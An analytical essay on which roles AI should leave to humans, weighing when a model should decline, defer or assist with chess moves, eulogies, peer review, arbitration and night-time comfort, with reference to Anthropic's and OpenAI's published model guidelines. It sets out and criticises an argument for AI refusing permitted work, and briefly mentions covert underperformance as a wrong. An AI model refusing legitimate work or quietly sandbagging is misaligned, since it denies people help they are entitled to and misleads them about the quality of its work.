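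Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, is more hopeful about pay. He argues that AI can't learn skills that people gain from first-hand experience, such as noticing that a pupil has stopped listening, because no training data contains that experience. In his model, some work therefore stays human permanently, and wages for these skills rise as AI makes other work cheap. He expects nurses and primary school teachers to do better than clerks and paralegals. He gives the example of IKEA, which retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers after a chatbot took over nearly half of customer enquiries.

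Wong's argument is about what machines can do rather than whom customers prefer. If AI learned from cameras and from its own work with pupils, it might acquire some of these skills, and teachers would then have to rely on parents' preference for a human. He also says the long-run gain in wages depends on how much work humans still do, which his model doesn't predict.

Customers who prefer human workers also need the money to pay them. If most income goes to the owners of machines, demand for human services depends on what those owners want, and Trammell expects wealth to end up with people who would rather invest than spend. Ozimek proposes redistributing income and subsidising wages. Suppose a café's customers value a waiter's company at $9 an hour and nobody will do the job for less than $12. A subsidy of $4 an hour makes the job worthwhile for both sides. The subsidy works only if customers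 value the waiter's company, but they don't have to value it enough to pay a living wage.

Such a policy is easier for a country that has grown rich from AI. Imas warns that his argument applies less well to poorer countries that depend on making goods for richer ones. If a clothing town in Bangladesh loses its orders to automated factories abroad, its seamstresses can't all become personal trainers or music teachers, because their neighbours will have lost their wages too.

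## Whether an AI system should decline, defer or help

Customers influence which work stays human through what they pay for, and governments through what they permit. AI companies also influence it through how they train their models to respond when someone asks for a verdict, a sermon or a chess move.

Suppose the committee of a village poetry competition asks an AI system to pick the winner. The system could decline to judge and tell the committee so. It could defer by setting out the strengths of each poem and leaving the choice to the committee. It could assist with a separable part of the job, such as removing the poets' names or checking that no entry is longer than 40 lines. It could also pick the winner as long as the poets are told that an AI judged their work, because the committee would deceive them by announcing the AI's choice as its own.

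### The argument for declining

A developer who wanted its models to refuse some of these requests outright could reason like this:

1. Some activities have a value that depends on a human performing them.
2. When an AI performs one of them, it destroys that value or counterfeits it.
3. Nobody should destroy or counterfeit something valuable without the consent of the people affected.
4. An AI should therefore decline such requests unless those people consent.

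The first premise is true of a footrace and, on Catholic teaching, of absolution. For many other activities, people merely prefer a human, which gives an AI little reason to refuse. A woman who asks a program for a poem to read on the train has shown that she doesn't mind a machine writing it. If she wants the poem for her husband's birthday, his preferences matter too, but she probably knows them better than any AI.

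The second premise conflates deception with displacement. A chess player who secretly uses an engine deceives his opponent, but everyone at the Beijing half-marathon knew which runners were robots, and the humans still had their own race. Robots could nonetheless displace human runners if sponsors and spectators came to prefer the robot race and the organisers dropped the other one. Disclosure prevents deception but would not prevent this, because spectators would already know they were watching robots.

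Sometimes an AI fails to produce something valuable but avoids the harm of destroying or faking it. For example, a Catholic who knowingly asks a chatbot for absolution doesn't receive it, but he can still go to a priest.

Requiring consent for deception is reasonable, because someone who knowingly agrees to a fiction is no longer deceived. Requiring consent from workers before displacing them is too demanding. The first people who bought cars didn't need the consent of coachmen, even though they were helping to end the coachmen's trade. Workers who lose their living this way may have a claim to compensation or retraining, but a right to veto every rival would have let hand weavers block the power loom.

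It is also easy to ask the wrong people for consent. Suppose two friends, both rated 1500, agree to use engines in a rated online game. Neither deceives the other. But under the usual Elo formula with an adjustment factor of 20, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. Their next opponents will take those ratings as measures of unaided play. The friends can't consent on those opponents' behalf, but they can switch to an unrated game.

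The argument also needs the premise that helping someone deceive others can be wrong even if the helper tells no lie. When a chess player cheats by using an AI's suggested move, the player does the deceiving. But most people would also blame a coach who signalled moves from the audience, and it is hard to see why an AI with equally good evidence of what was happening should be free to help.

With these repairs, the argument supports declining when an AI has good reason to think that a user will pass its work off as a human's to people who are entitled to rely on that claim and haven't agreed to accept AI work. It doesn't support declining when everyone will know that an AI did the work.

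### What refusing would cost

A man writing a eulogy for his mother knows what she would have thought of his using AI, how well he writes and how little he has slept, while an AI has only what he has typed. If it refuses to help on the grounds that a son should find his own words, it overrules him on a decision that is mostly his.

Refusing also does the most harm to people with few alternatives. A company director who has to give a eulogy can pay a speechwriter, but a cleaner who is still learning the local language may have nobody to ask. If the value of a eulogy lies in the speaker having composed it, a speechwriter removes that value just as an AI does, so refusing would mainly protect ghostwriters' income.

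If an AI declined tasks according to its developer's taste, it would impose that taste on many people who don't share it. Pope Leo told priests in Rome not to prepare homilies with AI, while the steward of a temple in Kyoto sees nothing wrong with a robot preacher. An AI that refused to write any sermon would impose the pope's view on the temple, whereas one that wrote sermons on request would leave each free to follow its own rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions", and a ban on sermons would seem arbitrary to a temple that welcomes machine preaching.

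### Defaults that nobody chose

These objections treat each request separately, but a popular model answers the same request so often that its responses can change what people expect of each other. Suppose each of 1,000 people in a town sends one thank-you letter a year and receives one. Recipients value a letter partly because the sender spent an evening on it. An AI draft saves its sender effort worth £5 but makes readers slightly less sure that any letter is sincere, which lowers the value of each of the 1,000 letters by a penny, or £10 in total.

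One sender who uses AI gains £5 and costs the town £10 in total. If everyone does it, each person saves £5 but receives a letter worth £10 less, so they all end up £5 worse off. This happens even though each of them made a sensible choice and nobody decided that sincere letters should disappear. The same could happen to eulogies, references and apologies.

The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If each AI draft took only a tenth of a penny off the value of every letter, it would cost the town £1 and save the sender £5, and the town would be better off without the old custom. Nobody has measured the real effect for any of these practices. People have also given up some customs, such as leaving engraved cards when they called on neighbours, without much regret.

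Even if people lose something real when an AI does these tasks for them, refusal would not be the best remedy, since a user turned away by one AI can go to another. Developers have milder options. When someone asks for a eulogy, a model could write a finished speech from a name and two dates, or it could first ask what the speaker remembers. Asking first takes a few minutes longer but leaves much more of the speech to the person giving it. A user in a hurry can skip the question, so this default influences how people write eulogies without taking away anyone's choice.

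### Who may decide

Users have the best claim to decide matters that mainly concern them, such as how to thank a friend. Other participants can waive what the user owes them, as an opponent does when she agrees to a casual game where engines are allowed. Institutions set the rules for the activities they run. A chess federation's ban on engines gives an AI a reason to decline to help during the federation's games, even if the exact boundary is arbitrary, because everyone who enters relies on the ban. The federation has no say over two friends playing in a park. Legislators can bind all of these parties, and can protect people who had no real part in an agreement, such as customers of a retailer that writes AI arbitration into its terms of sale.

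Developers have the weakest claim to decide, since they neither take part in these activities nor answer to those who do. But they can't avoid choosing, because a model has to respond somehow when no rule applies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Lawfare objects that these are the values of Western, educated and rich democracies and centre on the autonomous individual. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* compares AI companies to legislatures, because their documents set the limits of acceptable conduct for everyone who uses their products.

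People can't easily dispute rules they don't understand. University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes an article in which critics argue that if Anthropic thought the public would find its constitution inaccessible, it should have written a version that suited them better. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing a document helps people understand it, but doesn't give a chess federation or a hospice any say in what it requires.

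A developer can reduce the problem by following the rules that legislators and institutions have made. Where no rules exist, the developer can leave the choice to the user unless the result would deceive somebody else.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Claude's constitution has no rule about roles that should stay human or about users who cheat at games or exams. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, none of which reserves a role for humans: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

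Anthropic and OpenAI both insist on human oversight of AI. Anthropic says Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of the Model Spec with similar requirements for OpenAI's models. Anthropic bases its case on outcomes, because people can't yet verify whether a model's values are good enough to trust. It expects to allow more independence as people learn to verify this. It doesn't argue that oversight would lose its value if a trustworthy machine did it.

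Anthropic's firmest rule on these questions is that Claude should never deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A company that builds a product on Claude can give it a different name and personality but can't waive this rule. A user can waive it by setting up a role-play in which Claude plays a human, since the user knows the character is fictional.

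Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) applies its honesty rules only to Claude's own assertions. If a user passes off Claude's poem as his own, Claude has not lied, and whether it should have helped depends mainly on the harm. The constitution's factors include how likely and severe the harm is, whether the people affected consented, and whether the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere. If a user asks for a move in a rated chess game, the opponent's lack of consent counts against helping, but she loses only a few rating points and the user could cheat with a free engine anyway. Careful readers could disagree about whether Claude should suggest the move.

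The constitution is more helpful on dependence. It says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the situation changes if she has said she wants to improve. Similarly, a man giving a eulogy on Friday needs a speech, while a trainee minister who will give hundreds of eulogies may need practice more. The constitution thus protects the value an activity has for the person doing it, if that person wants to keep it.

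Anthropic also discourages casual refusals. The company says unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and lists moralising at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance as a fault. When Claude declines, it should do so openly. It need not give its reasons, but it must not do a worse job while implying that this is its best.

OpenAI's principle of acting with care comes closer to covering human-only roles. It includes following relevant social and professional norms, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. If scientists in a field expect reviewers to write their own reviews, that expectation is a professional norm. Another principle, facilitating human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This gives a model reason to help a student think through an essay, but also to respect the choice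 of someone who wants the essay written for her.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who asks for help with an angry email and may later regret sending it. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model that followed this guidance could ask a son whether he would rather start a eulogy from his own memories, and then write it if he said no. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, which leaves models and readers with little guidance on difficult cases. The eulogy is a difficult case because respecting the son's choice and preserving his part in the speech can require different responses.

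### Six requests

Four questions make particular requests easier to compare.

| Request | Does a rule apply? | Whom could it mislead? | Is a human available? | What could an AI do separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A move in a rated chess game | Usually a ban on outside help | The opponent and later opponents | The player | Analyse the game afterwards |
| Arbitration that both sides request | Depends on the country | Nobody, if both sides know | Usually, at a price | Summarise claims, draft a decision |
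| A confidential peer review | Usually the journal's or funder's | Editor and authors | The invited reviewer | Polish the reviewer's own comments |
| A eulogy | Rarely | Possibly the mourners | The speaker | Ask questions, arrange and shorten |
| Comfort at 3 a.m. | Not for ordinary conversation | The user, about who is there | Often not | Help the user reach someone |
| A youth match with no referee | The league's | Nobody | Usually a parent | Explain rules, keep time |

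The chess request is hard to judge because an AI often can't tell whether a game is in progress. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If 950 of them wanted to study the position and 50 wanted to cheat, refusing everyone would turn away 19 honest players for each cheat, and the cheats could still use a free engine. But if the message adds that the user has four minutes left on the clock in a rated game, most senders are probably cheating. The AI should then decline and offer to go through the game afterwards. It shouldn't secretly suggest a bad move as a punishment, since that would also be deceptive. If the user is playing correspondence chess under a federation that allows engines, the AI can suggest a move.

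Suppose two builders disagree about a £3,000 invoice. A human arbitrator would cost them £2,000, and both would rather have a program decide by tonight. If the law allows it, an AI has little reason to refuse, because nobody is deceived and each side gives up only its own claim to a human decision. The AI must establish that both sides agree. If one builder types for both, it should ask the other to confirm the terms and put his own case. It should also raise any legal doubts before it starts, much as Askell and colleagues say a surgeon with concerns about an operation should decline it beforehand rather than stop partway through. Where the law requires a human arbitrator, the AI could offer a non-binding opinion or a draft for the arbitrator to consider.

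Peer review requires more caution because the harm may happen before the AI responds. A reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript against a funder's rules has already broken them, and a refusal can't undo that. It can still prevent the further wrong of sending the editor a machine's judgement under the reviewer's name. The AI could ask what the journal permits. If the reviewer says the rules allow help with understanding a paper, the AI can explain a statistical method and leave the assessment to her. She might be lying, but then much of the responsibility is hers. She can also tell the editor that she has no time for the review, an honest alternative that a chess player cheating in the middle of a game lacks.

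Mourners at a funeral expect the speaker to mean what he says, but few assume that he wrote every phrase without help. A son can sincerely deliver a eulogy that an AI drafted if he supplies the memories, reads the draft and decides that it is right. He adopts the words as his own, unlike someone whose program sends an apology without his knowledge. A more serious risk is that the AI could make up a story, such as his mother teaching him to fish, if he provides only a name and two dates. It should leave a gap for a real memory or keep to what he has told it. Beyond that, it should help as much as he wants, and he can decide whether to mention the help.

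Someone who can't sleep after a bereavement may have nobody to call at 3 a.m. Declining to comfort them would protect nothing, because there is no human comfort for the AI to displace. The AI should be honest about what it is and shouldn't claim to share the user's grief. It also shouldn't answer every sad message with a referral. Askell and colleagues warn that training a model always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Claude suggests such help by default, but a user who only wants to vent can turn the suggestions off if there are no signs of risk. If the user's life may be in danger, Claude must always point them to emergency services.

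By the hundredth night, the user may have stopped calling a sister who would gladly have talked to her at breakfast, so the AI could be displacing human comfort after all. Anthropic wants Claude to keep providing emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude might ask about the sister or help the user write to her. It shouldn't make its support conditional on the user contacting her sister, because the user may have good reasons for keeping her distance.

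Suppose the referee for an under-11 football match hasn't arrived and 20 children are waiting. Many leagues let a parent or coach stand in. If the parent doesn't know the offside rule, an AI on a phone can explain it in a minute, and it can also keep time. Helping a parent referee is better than having the AI referee from a video feed, partly because a parent can separate two squabbling children and stop play when one gets hurt. The children may also learn something from accepting a decision by a person they know, and the parent may volunteer again.

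If no adult will referee the children's match, the AI should not insist on a human referee, because the match might then be cancelled. The coaches could agree to let the AI decide whether the ball crossed the line and have the children settle fouls among themselves. Nobody is deceived, and the result of a friendly match matters little. If the result counts towards a league title, the coaches should check with the league first, since the other teams have an interest in who referees.

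### Testing what models do

A published rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick reports. *SpecEval* (2025) tests compliance by collecting responses from a developer's model and having a model from the same developer judge whether they follow the developer's specification. A model that misreads a rule may make the same mistake when judging, so *SpecEval* also uses judges from other companies.

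An audit of this kind can check whether Claude admits to being an AI, because Anthropic has a rule about it, but not whether Claude handles chess cheats or eulogies correctly, where no rule defines a correct response. No published test appears to cover how models respond to requests for human-only roles in general.

Researchers could design such a test without much difficulty by writing pairs of requests that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether a chess game is rated, whether a journal permits AI, or whether both sides have agreed to arbitration. They would record whether the model declined, deferred, assisted or did the whole task. A model that responds to the right reasons should help with nearly all the unrated games and few of the rated ones. A model that refuses 30% of both is cautious about chess in general, and one that helps with all of them is disregarding the opponents in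 rated games. Other pairs could vary facts that shouldn't matter, such as whether the person asking for a eulogy writes fluent English.

Chess players, editors and recently bereaved people would be better judges of the responses than another model, because the question is what those people are entitled to expect. The researchers should also find out what users do after a refusal. If a model turns away 100 people who want company at night and only five then reach another person, the other 95 get no help from the model or from a person.
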